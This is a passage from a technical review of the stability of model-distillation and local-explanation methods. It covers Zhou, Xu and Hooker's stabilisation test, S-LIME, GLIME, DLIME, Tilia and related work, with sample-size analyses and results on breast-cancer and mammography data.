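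Zhou, Xu and Hooker make a pool of trees by drawing 100 samples of pseudo-data and growing a CART tree on each. For formulas, the pool is the final generation of the evolutionary search, and for rule lists it is the combined output of the ten sampling runs described earlier. Step 2 uses a new sample, so a candidate gains no advantage from overfitting the data it was fitted to. Each round also starts with a new pool, so a structure missing from one round can appear in the next.

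The procedure can use far more than $n$ pseudo-data points. If each of the 100 candidate trees has its own sample of size $n$, a single round with $n = 100{,}000$ takes about 10 million predictions from the forest.

### How much pseudo-data a gap in loss requires

Suppose the leader's average loss is lower than a rival's by $d$, and the difference between their losses varies from one input to the next with standard deviation $s$. The estimated probability that a second sample would reverse their order is $\Phi(-\sqrt{n}\,d/(\sqrt{2}\,s))$. This is the formula from the previous section for two competing splits, with losses in place of Gini indexes. The probability falls below $\alpha$ once the sample size exceeds

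$$n' = \frac{2 Z_\alpha^2 s^2}{d^2}.$$

Realistic values of $d$ and $s$ might come from two trees that differ on 4% of inputs. On each of those inputs, one tree gives the forest's label a probability of 0.73 and the other gives it 0.27, so their cross-entropy losses differ by about 1. If the better tree gives the higher probability on 52.5% of those inputs, then $d$ is about 0.002 and $s$ is about 0.2. The trees' fidelity differs by only 0.2 percentage points. With $\alpha = 0.05$, $Z_\alpha$ is 1.645, and the formula gives about 54,000 points. Halving $d$ to 0.001 quadruples this to about 216,000.

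With several rivals, the analyst needs the sum of the probabilities to fall below $\alpha$. No simple formula gives the required $n$, so Zhou, Xu and Hooker hold the observed gaps and standard deviations fixed and raise $n$ in steps of, for example, 10% until the predicted sum is below $\alpha$. This search still works when the sum is above 0.5, where the formula for approximation trees fails. The table gives the required sample size when $s = 0.2$ and every rival is behind the leader by the same amount.

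| Gap in average loss | 1 rival | 10 rivals | 99 rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 13,500 | 33,000 | 54,000 |
| 0.002 | 54,000 | 133,000 | 216,000 |
| 0.001 | 216,000 | 531,000 | 865,000 |

Going from one rival to 99 increases the number of points needed about as much as halving the gap does. Zhou, Xu and Hooker set the maximum at 100,000 points, which is too few for five of the nine cases.

These figures are also somewhat optimistic, because the analyst has to use the observed gap instead of the true one. If the true gap is 0.002 and there is one rival, a sample of 54,000 points will pass the test only about half the time, since the observed gap is as likely to be below 0.002 as above it. The analyst would need about 130,000 points for a 90% chance of passing.

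### What happened in 100 refits

Zhou, Xu and Hooker tested the method on the mammography and breast-cancer data. For each data set they trained one random forest, kept it fixed, and repeated the distillation 100 times for each kind of student. Students were limited to three levels or three rules, as before, and the tolerance was 0.05. Each refit started with 1,000 points, and the refits without stabilisation used only those 1,000.

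The table follows the structure that was most common after stabilisation.

| Data set | Student | Share of refits without stabilisation | Share with stabilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography | Tree | 44% | 100% |
| Mammography | Rule list | 19% | 94% |
| Mammography | Formula | 66% | 83% |
| Breast cancer | Tree | 11% | 94% |
| Breast cancer | Rule list | 33% | 100% |
| Breast cancer | Formula | 48% | 95% |

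In every row except the mammography rule list, the most common structure with stabilisation was also the most common without it. For the mammography list, the most common structure without stabilisation had a 21% share. It used the same three rules as the stabilised list but started with patients of 60 or over whose mass had an ill-defined margin, whereas the stabilised list starts with irregular shape. The first rule in a falling rule list picks out the highest-risk group, so readers of the two lists would disagree about which patients are most at risk according to the forest.

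Among the breast-cancer trees, stabilisation removed dozens of uncommon structures, but one tree with worst perimeter at its root appeared in 5% of refits both before and after. Another tree with worst perimeter at its root appeared in a further 1% of the stabilised refits. All the other stabilised trees had worst radius at the root, so stabilisation did not fully resolve the near tie between these two measurements.

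The results for different students are not directly comparable. For the rule lists, Zhou, Xu and Hooker divided the breast-cancer features into intervals with equal numbers of cases and used only the last ten of the 30 features to save computing time. The 100% for the rule list therefore comes from an easier choice than the one required for the trees.

As with approximation trees, it is unclear how much of the improvement is due to the test, because the stabilised refits could use up to 100 times as much pseudo-data as the others. When Zhou, Xu and Hooker lowered this limit, the structures became less stable, which suggests that the amount of pseudo-data matters a lot.

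Zhou, Xu and Hooker note that the stabilised students selected very similar features. On the breast-cancer data, the tree, the rule list and the formula all use worst radius, worst area and worst concave points (a measure of indentations in the outline of the nucleus). On the mammography data, all three use irregular shape and age 60 or over, but only the tree and the rule list use spiculated margin. This agreement is some evidence that the forest depends on those features, although all three students learned from the same kind of pseudo-data and would share any distortion in it.

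### A tie that the test cannot break

The 100% for the mammography tree is surprising. Without stabilisation, at least 27% of refits gave a tree with circumscribed margin at the root and irregular shape below it, whereas the winning tree has irregular shape at the root and circumscribed margin below. As explained earlier, one of these margin-first trees sorts patients into exactly the same eight leaves as the winner. If the analyst fits both trees to the same data, they make identical predictions, so the gap in loss is zero and the test can't distinguish them, however much pseudo-data is used.

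CART probably determined the order of the questions before the test, when it grew the candidate trees. It picks the root question by Gini gain, so if irregular shape has a slightly larger gain, nearly every tree grown on a large sample will start with it. Margin-first trees then disappear from the pool, and the leading tree is no longer compared with them. In that case, the order is reproducible because CART is greedy, and its reproducibility is not evidence that it describes the forest better than the other order. A tree-growing method that did not favour either order would keep producing both, and the procedure would run to its maximum every time.

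An analyst could avoid the problem by counting logically equivalent trees as the same structure. Zhou, Xu and Hooker do this for formulas, but not for trees.

### Why one formula reached only 83%

A tolerance of 0.05 means that two refits should give different structures at most about 5% of the time. If only two structures occur, the more common one needs a share of at least 97.4%. By that standard, the shares of 94% and 95% are slightly low, although with only 100 refits some of the shortfall could be chance. The mammography formula clearly falls short. Its most common form has a share of 83% and the next most common has 10%, so two refits would give different formulas about 30% of the time.

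One possible cause is the maximum sample size. The winning formula adds up irregular shape, circumscribed margin and age 60 or over, and the runner-up has oval shape in place of age. If the two have nearly the same loss, the procedure can reach the maximum of 100,000 points without separating them, and it then returns whichever has the lower loss. Zhou, Xu and Hooker acknowledge that the maximum can compromise stability. They don't report how many refits reached it, so it's unclear how many of the returned students had passed the test.

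The winning formula may also have been missing from some of the pools. The test estimates whether another sample would change the choice among the candidates already in the pool, but each refit generates a new pool. If the evolutionary search found the best formula in only nine out of ten refits, that formula's share could not exceed 90%, even with unlimited pseudo-data. In the other refits, the test could pass comfortably with the wrong formula ranked first.

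This is a bigger risk for formulas than for trees. When Zhou, Xu and Hooker varied the size of the pool, ten candidates were enough for very good results with trees, but formulas needed at least 10,000, the number used in the main experiments. They think that a smaller population of formulas easily gets stuck on a poor solution or does not have time to converge. Trees are easier because each candidate comes from its own sample. A structure that CART produces one time in ten has a 65% chance of being in a pool of ten trees and is almost certain to be in a pool of 100. Larger samples in later rounds make the best structure even more common.

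### Comparison with approximation trees and S-LIME

Zhou, Xu and Hooker also ran approximation trees and S-LIME on the two data sets, again with a tolerance of 0.05, starting from 1,000 points and allowing up to 100,000. S-LIME is a stabilised version of LIME, and its structure here is an ordered list of the five features that best explain a single prediction. The table shows the share of refits that produced the most common structure.

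| Data set | Generic method (tree) | Approximation tree | S-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography | 100% | 80% | 55% |
| Breast cancer | 94% | 14% | 93% |

They conclude that their method is more consistent than the other two. They suspect that building a student step by step makes it harder to control for multiple tests, because each choice depends on the earlier ones.

The S-LIME figures allow only a limited comparison, because an ordered list of five features explains one prediction, while a tree describes the whole forest. The variation is also smaller than it looks. On the mammography data, the first three features were the same in every refit, and 81% of refits chose the same five features, in one of two orders. On the breast-cancer data, all 100 refits chose the same five features, and 7% swapped two in the middle of the list.

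The approximation trees are closer to a fair comparison, but their mammography result has a similar explanation. The trees in the other 20% of refits use the same three tests as those in the 80%: irregular shape, circumscribed margin, and age 60 or over. Only the order of shape and margin differs, so both kinds of tree divide patients into the same groups. The generic method also applies the tolerance to the whole tree, while an approximation tree applies it to each split. With seven splits and a tolerance of 0.05, the chance that at least one split in an approximation tree changes can be as high as 35%.

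The tolerance cannot explain a share as low as 14% for breast cancer. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker found 69% for approximation trees on breast-cancer data, even though their trees had five levels and they counted different cut-offs as different trees. They allowed five times as much pseudo-data per split and matched the noise in it to the range of each feature. Zhou, Xu and Hooker used a fixed bandwidth of 2, which would make the noise far larger than the concave-points measurements, which are small fractions, unless the features were rescaled first. Their paper does not mention rescaling.

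The instability was mostly at the bottom of these trees. The four most common approximation trees, which account for 43% of refits, have the same first three questions and differ only at the third level. Their root question is about worst perimeter, while the generic method's tree nearly always starts with worst radius. An analyst who used only one method could therefore get a fairly consistent root question, but which question would depend on the method.

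### Why larger students are harder to stabilise

Stabilisation did not seem to help with seven-level trees on the breast-cancer data. Zhou, Xu and Hooker explain that trees of this size perform so similarly that the test needs more pseudo-data than anyone could compute. Raising the maximum amount of pseudo-data generally gave more stable trees, but the amount needed rose steeply with depth.

The number of possible structures grows very quickly with the depth of the tree. On these data, there are about 22 billion ways to assign features to the questions of a three-level tree and about $10^{188}$ for a full seven-level tree, which has 127 questions.

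Zhou, Xu and Hooker describe the effect of size in a theorem. Let $N$ be the number of candidate structures. For any two candidates, divide the true gap in their average loss by the standard deviation of the difference, and let $\eta^*$ be the smallest of these ratios, ignoring signs. The theorem gives an upper bound on the probability that a sample of $n$ points fails the test:

$$\omega_2 \le N\sqrt{\frac{8}{\pi}\log\frac{N}{2\alpha}}\; e^{-n\eta^{*2}/2}.$$

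Allowing larger students raises $N$ and usually lowers $\eta^*$, because the two closest structures are likely to be closer together when there are more of them. Both changes raise the bound, but the change in $\eta^*$ matters more, because halving it requires four times as many points to keep the exponential term the same.

The direction of these effects is right, but the bound itself is too low. With two candidates, a gap of 0.002, a standard deviation of 0.2 and 100,000 points, it puts the chance of failing the test at no more than 4%. A direct calculation gives 20%. The error comes from a step in the proof that drops a term as negligible for large samples, although its effect on the exponent grows with $n$. Before that step, the exponent is

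$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\sqrt{n}\,\eta^* - \sqrt{2}\,Z_{\alpha/(N-1)}\big)^2,$$

which gives a valid bound when $\sqrt{n}\,\eta^*$ is the larger of the two terms. This version also shows a further cost of having more candidates, because $Z_{\alpha/(N-1)}$ rises with $N$.

Another part of the theorem shows that, with high probability, the next sample size the test requires is below $4n\log n \cdot N^2\log(N/2\alpha)$. For 1,000 points and 100 candidates, this bound is about 1.9 billion, so it is not much use for planning. A more basic problem for trees is that the theorem does not apply if the candidates include two logically equivalent trees with the same leaf probabilities, because $\eta^*$ is then zero.

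Another likely reason for the failure at seven levels is that a pool of 100 trees can contain at most 100 of the possible structures. If each structure is rare, the next refit will generate a largely different pool. A structure that CART produces one time in 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of being in the pool. Using more pseudo-data to compare the candidates would not add a missing structure to the pool, but using more to grow them might.

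The loss function may also contribute. A seven-level tree can have 128 leaves, so with 1,000 points there are about eight in each on average. Many leaves will contain only one of the forest's labels and predict it with a probability of 1. If the forest gives the opposite label to a new point in such a leaf, the cross-entropy loss is infinite unless the software limits it. A few such points can dominate the average and make $s$ very large. An analyst could reduce the problem by requiring a minimum number of points in each leaf or keeping the predicted probabilities away from 0 and 1.

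### Stability that comes from unlikely inputs

The choice of pseudo-data also affects how easily the test can separate the candidates. This may be why independent sampling gave more stable three-level trees than kernel smoothing on the breast-cancer data, though it did not help with deeper trees.

Suppose, for example, that a split on worst radius and a matching split on worst perimeter send only 2% of realistic nuclei to different sides. If both splits are near the middle of their feature's distribution, drawing the two features independently will send about 50% to different sides. The ratio of the gap to its standard deviation grows roughly with the square root of the share sent to different sides, so it could be five times as large. The analyst would then need only a twenty-fifth as much pseudo-data.

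But almost all the extra disagreements are on impossible nuclei. A tree that always chose radius because of them would be reproducible, but an unresolved tie on realistic inputs is more informative about how the forest treats patients.

### Later work

In the journal version of their paper (*Machine Learning*, 2024), Zhou, Xu and Hooker describe the average loss as the student's estimated fidelity. Their experiments still use the same two medical data sets. Lu and Lee published their own method for trees the following year, citing approximation trees but not the generic method. The Alan Turing Institute's online catalogue of techniques lists the paper by Zhou, Xu and Hooker on its *model distillation* page, but wrongly describes it as a framework for benchmarking with standardised evaluation protocols.

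*$\phi$-Table* (2025) fits a linear student to a black box's predictions, using the features that rank highest under SHAP, a method that divides each prediction into contributions from the features. To measure stability, it refits the student on 50 bootstrap samples, drawn with replacement from the original cases, and compares the coefficients. On bike-hire data, the linear student approximated the black box less well than on any other data set, yet its coefficients were fairly stable on average. The generic method could also produce a stable student that imitates its teacher badly, because it picks the candidate with the lowest loss even if every candidate within the size limit is a poor imitation. Analysts who use it should therefore report the winner's fidelity as well as its share of refits.

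*Interpretable AI with Local Distillation* (2026) handles instability differently for students that describe the teacher near one case. It refits the student many times with added randomness and reports how often each feature is selected, while keeping the teacher's predictions and the weights that define the neighbourhood fixed. Fitting to random subsets of the data instead could change the neighbourhood, especially when a few cases carry most of the weight, and a reader could mistake that change for instability in the student. Analysts could report selection frequencies for global students too. For the breast-cancer forest, they could print the winning tree with a note that 94% of refits began with worst radius and 6% with worst perimeter.

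## Can explanations of single predictions be made stable?

A patient whose mass the forest classifies as malignant will want to know why, but a tree describing all patients may not show the reasons in her case. A local surrogate can be as simple as a weighted sum of five features, but drawing new pseudo-data can change which five it uses. Most research on this instability concerns LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016.

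### How LIME explains one prediction

Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, point out that LIME closely resembles model distillation. To explain the forest's prediction for one patient, the analyst takes four steps:

1. Make $n$ artificial patients by randomly altering the real patient's record.
2. Get the forest's predicted probability of malignancy for each of them.
3. Give each one a weight that is larger the more closely it resembles the real patient.
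4. Choose $k$ features and fit a linear model that uses only those.

If $f(x_i)$ is the teacher's prediction for artificial patient $x_i$, the fit in the last step solves

$$\min_{w_0,\,w}\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi(x_i)\,\big(f(x_i) - w_0 - w\cdot x_i\big)^2 \quad \text{with at most } k \text{ non-zero entries in } w.$$

This is weighted least squares. A common choice for the weights is $\pi(x_i) = \exp(-\lVert x_i - x\rVert^2/\sigma^2)$, where $x$ is the real patient's record and the kernel width $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

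Trying every set of $k$ features would take too long, so the analyst usually chooses them with the lasso, a form of linear regression with a penalty proportional to the total size of the weights. Under a heavy penalty, all the weights are zero. As the analyst reduces the penalty, features enter the model one after another. The analyst stops at $k$ features and then sets their weights with a weighted regression without the penalty.

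### What changes the explanation

Zhou, Hooker and Wang trained a forest of 500 trees on the breast-cancer data and ran LIME 100 times on the same test case. Each run used 1,000 artificial cases and listed five features. Only three features appeared in every list, and their order varied.

The kernel width also changes the explanation, and this effect is not due to chance. Suppose a teacher's predicted risk jumps from 20% to 80% at age 60, and the patient is 55. If the artificial patients' ages, after weighting, follow a bell curve around 55 with a standard deviation of 2 years, very few are over 60, and the fitted line rises by only 0.5 percentage points per year. With a standard deviation of 5 years, it rises by 2.9 points per year, and age looks far more important. With 20 years, the slope falls back to 1.2 points. Adding pseudo-data doesn't help in choosing which slope to report, since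 each is correct for its own neighbourhood. A forest's predictions change in steps like this one, so in a small enough neighbourhood they may not change at all, and every feature would get a weight of zero.

The number of features matters because later features are usually harder to separate. In the breast-cancer example, explanations limited to three features would have listed the same three every time, while explanations with five would have differed in the last two places.

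### S-LIME: testing each feature as it enters

Zhou, Hooker and Wang stabilise the list with S-LIME, which builds on least-angle regression. This algorithm traces the order in which features enter the lasso. It starts with all weights at zero and finds the feature most correlated with the residuals, the part of the teacher's predictions that the student does not yet explain. It increases that feature's weight until a second feature is equally correlated with the residuals. It then moves both weights together until a third feature's correlation matches theirs, and so on.

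Each time a feature is about to enter the explanation, S-LIME compares its correlation to the runner-up's, using the repeat-sample test described earlier for tree splits. If the leading feature fails the test, the analyst draws as many more artificial cases as the test requires, up to a cap, and starts again from the first feature. If the teacher is linear near the input and has equal coefficients on two features, sampling would reach the cap every time.

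Zhou, Hooker and Wang show that the lasso can be unstable even on an easy problem. In their example, the outcome is $x_1 + 0.75x_2 + 0.7x_3$, with no noise and three independent features. The lasso selected $x_3$ before $x_2$ in about 20% of samples of 1,000 points. The normal approximation behind the test gives almost the same figure. When the lasso is about to select its second feature, $x_2$ leads $x_3$ by 0.05 on average. With 1,000 points, the standard error of that lead is about 0.057, so the lead should be negative about 19% of the time. At a tolerance of 0.05, the test would require about 7,000 points if the observed lead were 0.05.

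To measure stability on real data, they ran each method 20 times on the same case and calculated the average feature overlap (Jaccard index) between pairs of runs, first for the first feature alone, then for the first two, and so on up to five. The table shows one case from the breast-cancer data and one from a sepsis-prediction task in intensive care. The teacher for sepsis was a recurrent neural network, a type designed for sequences. Its input was 25 measurements for each of 24 hours, or 600 features in all.

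| Features counted | Breast cancer, LIME | Breast cancer, S-LIME | Sepsis, LIME | Sepsis, S-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| First two | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| First three | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| First four | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| First five | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 1.00 |

The overlap can make the lists look more similar than they are. All the LIME runs on the breast-cancer case agreed on the first three features, so any two lists of four either match completely or share three of the five features they contain between them, for an overlap of 0.6. The average was 0.66, so only about 15% of pairs had the same four features. The S-LIME runs produced two lists, which differ in whether mean radius or worst concave points comes fifth. A split of 14 runs to 6 would give the overlap of 0.85.

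This breast-cancer case was also harder than most. Over 50 test cases, LIME's average overlap was 0.90 for the first feature and 0.80 for the first five, and S-LIME raised these only to 0.98 and 0.84. The improvement on the sepsis data was much larger, from 0.34 to 0.99 for the first five features. However, LIME used 1,000 artificial cases throughout, while S-LIME could use up to 10,000 on the breast-cancer data and 100,000 on the sepsis data. Zhou, Hooker and Wang did not run ordinary LIME with as many artificial cases, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the test itself. The test does give the analyst a way to choose the number of artificial cases for each prediction without repeated trials.

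The test also covers only the two leading features at each step and treats the earlier steps as fixed. Summing over all the rivals would be stricter, but Zhou, Hooker and Wang noticed no loss from leaving this out. That may not hold for every data set. When Zhou, Xu and Hooker tried S-LIME on the mammography forest in a later comparison, the most common ordered list appeared in only 55% of refits.

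In another experiment they used a function whose slopes are known, so they could have checked whether the stable order was also correct, but they report only that S-LIME gave the same features each time. Their expected order puts $x_1$ ahead of $x_2$, but the function is slightly steeper in $x_2$ at the point they chose (11.3 compared with 10.9).

S-LIME holds the teacher fixed, but different teachers can have different stable explanations. On the same kind of breast-cancer case, a support vector machine and a small neural network both had over 90% accuracy, but S-LIME selected different features for each. The support vector machine was much harder to explain stably. LIME's overlap for the first five features was 0.18, and S-LIME's was 0.67 even with up to 100,000 artificial cases.

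### What LIME converges to

LIME's coefficients approach a fixed limit as the amount of pseudo-data grows. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, prove this for the version that explains image classifiers and give a formula for the limit. They note that Garreau and von Luxburg had already proved essentially the same result for tabular data. For an image, LIME divides the picture into $d$ patches and creates the pseudo-data by making altered pictures in which each patch is hidden with probability ½. The student is a linear model whose inputs record which patches are visible.

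The limit is easiest to read when the kernel is very wide, so that all the altered pictures count equally. The coefficient of patch $j$ is then

$$\beta_j = \mathbb{E}[f \mid j \text{ visible}] - \mathbb{E}[f \mid j \text{ hidden}],$$

the difference between the teacher's average prediction with the patch and without it. The same formula applies to yes/no features that the analyst switches on and off at random. In the earlier example with features A and B, it gives 0.45 for A and 0.35 for B, the same differences that decided which feature the tree split on first. With a very narrow kernel and a patient who has both features, the coefficients are instead 0.4 and 0.3, the changes in the prediction when one feature is removed and the other stays.

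A limit for the coefficients does not guarantee a stable list, because two features can have nearly equal limits.

Garreau and Mardaoui also show how many altered pictures are enough to bring every coefficient within $\epsilon$ of its limit with high probability. Apart from constants and a logarithm, the number is $\epsilon^{-2}\, d^7 e^{4/\nu^2}$, where $\nu$ is their kernel width. At LIME's default of 0.25, the exponential factor alone is about $6\times10^{27}$. Far fewer pictures may be enough in practice. In their experiments with a simple shape detector, the coefficients closely matched the predicted limits with 1,000 pictures.

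### GLIME: drawing samples close to the input

Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, blame much of LIME's instability on drawing samples first and weighting them afterwards. If the kernel is narrow, nearly all the samples are so far from the input that their weights are close to zero. They give the weight of a picture with $m$ hidden patches as $e^{-m/\sigma^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the kernel width, so at a width of 0.25 it is $e^{-16m}$. With one hidden patch, the weight is about $10^{-7}$. In a picture with 20 patches, LIME usually hides about ten, which makes the weight about $10^{-70}$. Only about one in 50,000 altered versions of that picture has fewer than two hidden patches.

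These tiny weights also give too much influence to the ridge penalty, a term $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$ that the image version of LIME uses in place of the lasso to pull every coefficient towards zero. When the weighted errors are close to zero, the penalty outweighs them, so the coefficients also end up close to zero and are not very informative.

Garreau and Mardaoui describe the same default settings differently. They use the cosine distance, which grows much more slowly as patches are hidden, and their formula gives a picture with half its patches hidden a weight of about 0.5. They therefore consider the ridge penalty small enough to ignore. Tan, Tian and Li's explanation of the instability depends on their version of the kernel and may not apply to LIME as other people run it.

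For their version, Tan, Tian and Li prove that a sample size of order

$$\epsilon^{-2}\, d^{9}\, 2^{8d}\, e^{8/\sigma^2} \log(4d/\delta)$$

is enough to bring the coefficients within $\epsilon$ of their limit with probability $1-\delta$. This number grows exponentially with the number of features at every kernel width, and a narrow kernel multiplies it further. For 20 patches, $2^{8d}$ is about $10^{48}$.

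GLIME is a family of methods that build closeness to the original input into the sampling. One member, GLIME-Binomial, keeps each patch with probability $1/(1+e^{-1/\sigma^2})$ and gives every sample the same weight. Its explanations converge to the same limit as LIME's as the number of samples grows, but a sample size of order $\epsilon^{-2} d^5 e^{4/\sigma^2}\log(4d/\delta)$ is enough. Tan, Tian and Li conclude that LIME needs exponentially more samples.

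That does not follow from the two formulas, because each gives a number of samples that is enough but may be more than needed. With a very wide kernel, GLIME-Binomial keeps each patch with probability ½ and is practically the same method as LIME, so the two must need about the same number of samples. Yet LIME's formula gives a number larger by a factor of $d^4\,2^{8d}$, so it must greatly overestimate the samples needed in that case. The conclusion is more plausible for a narrow kernel. If only pictures with at most one hidden patch count, LIME draws one about once in 50,000 samples with 20 patches, and about once in 27 billion with 40.

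Tan, Tian and Li tested the methods on 100 photographs classified by a neural network. They ran each method with ten random seeds and measured how much the 20 highest-scoring patches overlapped between runs. At a width of 0.25, LIME's average overlap was about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 samples, while GLIME gave stable explanations with 200 to 400.

The stability result for GLIME-Binomial at this width may mean very little. By its formula, the method hides each patch with a probability of about one in nine million. A set of 400 pictures with 20 patches each gives only 8,000 chances to hide a patch, so almost certainly every picture would be identical to the original. Unless the experiments used a different scale for the kernel, the fitted coefficients would then be the same in every run and contain no information about which patches matter. The comparison at wider kernels is more useful.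 At a width of 1, the formula hides about 27% of the patches, and GLIME-Binomial still needed fewer samples than LIME, although LIME was also much more stable than with the narrower kernel.

Another version, GLIME-Gauss, adds random noise to the input instead of hiding patches of it. The analyst no longer has to choose what a hidden patch should look like, a choice that can change LIME's explanation. The analyst still has to choose the spread of the noise, and Tan, Tian and Li found that different spreads suited different sizes of neighbourhood.

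### Three other remedies and what they give up

DLIME removes the random draw. It clusters the teacher's training cases, finds the cluster closest to the case being explained and fits a linear student to the real cases in that cluster. The same case should then always get the same explanation. Zhou, Hooker and Wang point out that the analyst needs the training data and there may be few real cases nearby.

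Experiments suggest that this can greatly reduce fidelity. The usual measure for local students is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the teacher's predictions that the student reproduces. In *Tilia* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), DLIME's $R^2$ was 0.25 or lower on five of eight tabular data sets with random forests as teachers, and ordinary LIME did better on all five. These results need some caution because DLIME's explanations also varied widely between runs, which is odd for a deterministic method. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) found DLIME perfectly stable on eight data sets with a neural network as the teacher. DLIME's fidelity was lower than LIME's on four of these and slightly higher on the other four.

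OptiLIME keeps the random sampling but searches for a kernel width that balances stability against fidelity near the input. A wider kernel usually gives steadier coefficients because more of the samples count, but the student describes a larger region. In the example of the 55-year-old, widening the neighbourhood from 5 years to 20 would cut the reported effect of age by more than half. Zhou, Hooker and Wang add that OptiLIME does nothing to improve stability at any given width. In Bouyahia and Kalogeratos's tests, it was slightly less stable than LIME on all eight data sets, so the search does not necessarily pick a more stable width.

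Slack and co-authors developed a Bayesian version of LIME that reports the variation without reducing it. It gives an interval for each feature's importance, so a reader can see when two features are too close to rank. Zhou, Hooker and Wang consider their own test a counterpart to this method that does not require the analyst to choose a prior, meaning a statement of which coefficients were plausible beforehand. A single list of five features is easier to read than five overlapping intervals, but it does not show near ties.

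BayLIME uses a prior to stabilize the coefficients. A prior based on real knowledge can help, but a wrong one will pull every refit towards the same wrong answer.

### Replacing the linear student

These methods all keep a linear student, which can imitate the teacher poorly even close to the input. Li and colleagues replace it with a decision tree in their method, Tilia, and use cross-validation to choose a depth from 2 to 10. They tested Tilia on eight data sets with 4 to 168 features, explaining up to 30 test cases from each and repeating every explanation with five random seeds.

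Replacing the linear student with a tree improved fidelity in all 42 comparisons for LIME and S-LIME, raising $R^2$ by an average of 0.32 for LIME and 0.35 for S-LIME. Fidelity improved in only 12 of 21 comparisons with BayLIME, and rarely with DLIME. For LIME and S-LIME, stability hardly changed on average. Li and colleagues measure it by the Jaccard distance, which is one minus the overlap, so lower is better. The distance fell in 11 of 20 comparisons for each method. On average, it fell by 0.02 for LIME and rose by 0.03 for S-LIME. On the ionosphere data, which have 34 features, the distance for S-LIME rose from 0.23 to 0.44 for one class. The trees did better on the three data sets with 100 or more features, where the linear students had been least stable.

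Li and colleagues argue that trees should be more stable, because a small change in the sample cannot alter a split that beats the alternatives by a wide margin. This is true, but their argument doesn't cover near ties between splits, which cause most of the instability.

A tree ten levels deep can have 1,024 leaves, so Li and colleagues show the reader a score for each feature instead of the tree. The score is based on how much the feature's splits reduce the error. It is never negative, so they give it a positive sign for the class that the teacher predicted and a negative sign for the others. A patient therefore cannot learn from the sign whether a larger radius raised or lowered her predicted risk, as she could from a linear coefficient. Tilia took between 0.3 and 5.4 seconds per explanation, compared with less than 0.25 for LIME.

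Bouyahia and Kalogeratos use a neural decision tree as the student. They first fit an ordinary tree to the artificial cases, then replace its sharp cut-offs with smooth ones and adjust all the splits together, much as Frosst and Hinton did for a global student. Their teacher was a neural network with four hidden layers. The table gives the results for four of their eight data sets.

| Data set | Fidelity ($R^2$): linear | Tree | Neural tree | Stability: linear | Tree | Neural tree |
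|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 | 0.997 | 0.986 | 0.991 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 | 0.980 | 0.961 | 0.816 |
| California house prices | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.973 |
| Ames house prices | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.990 |

The neural tree had higher fidelity than the linear student on seven of the eight data sets, but lower stability on all eight. On the California data, an ordinary tree achieved most of that gain in fidelity with no loss of stability.

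These stability scores average the cosine similarity between the full sets of feature weights, where 1 means the weights are in exactly the same proportions. The similarity barely changes when two features with small, similar weights swap places. If one run gives four features weights of 1, 0.8, 0.30 and 0.29 and another reverses the last two, the similarity is above 0.999, but a list of the top three features would change. A score of 0.997 for LIME on the breast-cancer data is therefore compatible with the unstable lists that Zhou, Hooker and Wang found, even apart from the difference in teachers. The study also includes a method labelled S-LIME, which it describes as adjusting the size of the neighbourhood, whereas the published S-LIME adjusts the number of samples.

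Bouyahia and Kalogeratos suggest that some variation between runs is useful because it gives more chances of finding the most faithful explanation. A single run of the method yields an arbitrary one of the students it could produce, but an analyst could fit many students and keep the one with the highest fidelity on fresh samples.

### Predicting with the local model

*Interpretable AI with Local Distillation* takes a different approach, in which the local linear model makes the prediction and the teacher only guides the fit. The student then needs no separate check of whether it describes the model in use, since it is the model in use. For a new case $x^*$, the coefficients $\beta$ solve

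$$\min_{\beta}\; \tfrac12\sum_{j} S_j\,(y_j - x_j\cdot\beta)^2 + \frac{\mu}{2\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}}\,\big(f(x^*) - x^*\cdot\beta\big)^2 + \lambda\sum_k|\beta_k| .$$

The first term fits the student to the observed outcomes $y_j$ of real training cases, with a larger weight $S_j$ for cases whose predictions from the teacher $f$ are close to $f(x^*)$. The second term pulls the student towards the teacher's prediction for the new case, and the last term is the lasso penalty. The effective sample size $n_{\text{eff}} = 1/\sum_j S_j^2$ is roughly the number of training cases with substantial weight. The factor $\mu$ is the error of a single linear model used for all cases divided by the teacher's error. If the teacher is no better than that single model, the method uses the single model.

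The fit uses no artificial inputs, so it doesn't have the Monte Carlo variability that LIME has. But unlike in LIME, two patients are neighbours if the teacher gives them similar risks, even if one is at risk because of her age and the other because of the shape of the mass. The coefficients describe what distinguishes outcomes among people at that level of risk, which may differ from what would change the teacher's prediction for one of them.

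In one example, the task is to predict cars' fuel economy from eight features, and the teacher is TabPFN, a neural network pretrained for tabular data. On test cars, the average squared error was 10.81 for a single lasso model, 5.25 for TabPFN and 5.59 for the local models. The single model's cross-validated error was about twice the teacher's, and a typical local fit used the equivalent of 141 of the 235 training cars. With these values, the pull towards the teacher has about a sixth of the combined weight of the training cars, so most of the information comes from real outcomes.

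The lasso can still select different features after a small change in those outcomes, so the method reports how often each feature is selected across randomised refits. For one test car, the local model used seven features. Weight and model year appeared in every refit, cylinders in 75% and horsepower in 70%.

These percentages depend on how much noise the analyst adds. The recommended amount is the largest that keeps the typical prediction error within 5% of its original value. A theorem bounds how much changing one training outcome can change a selection frequency, and the bound shrinks as the noise grows. A frequency of 75% therefore measures sensitivity to a chosen amount of noise, and refits on newly collected car data might include cylinders more or less often.

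With eight features, most selections persisted despite the noise. A second example involved predicting the activity of the gene BRCA1 in breast tumours from 17,322 other genes. The median local model selected 94 genes, but typically only 15 of them appeared in more than 90% of the refits.

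## Which students vary less by design?

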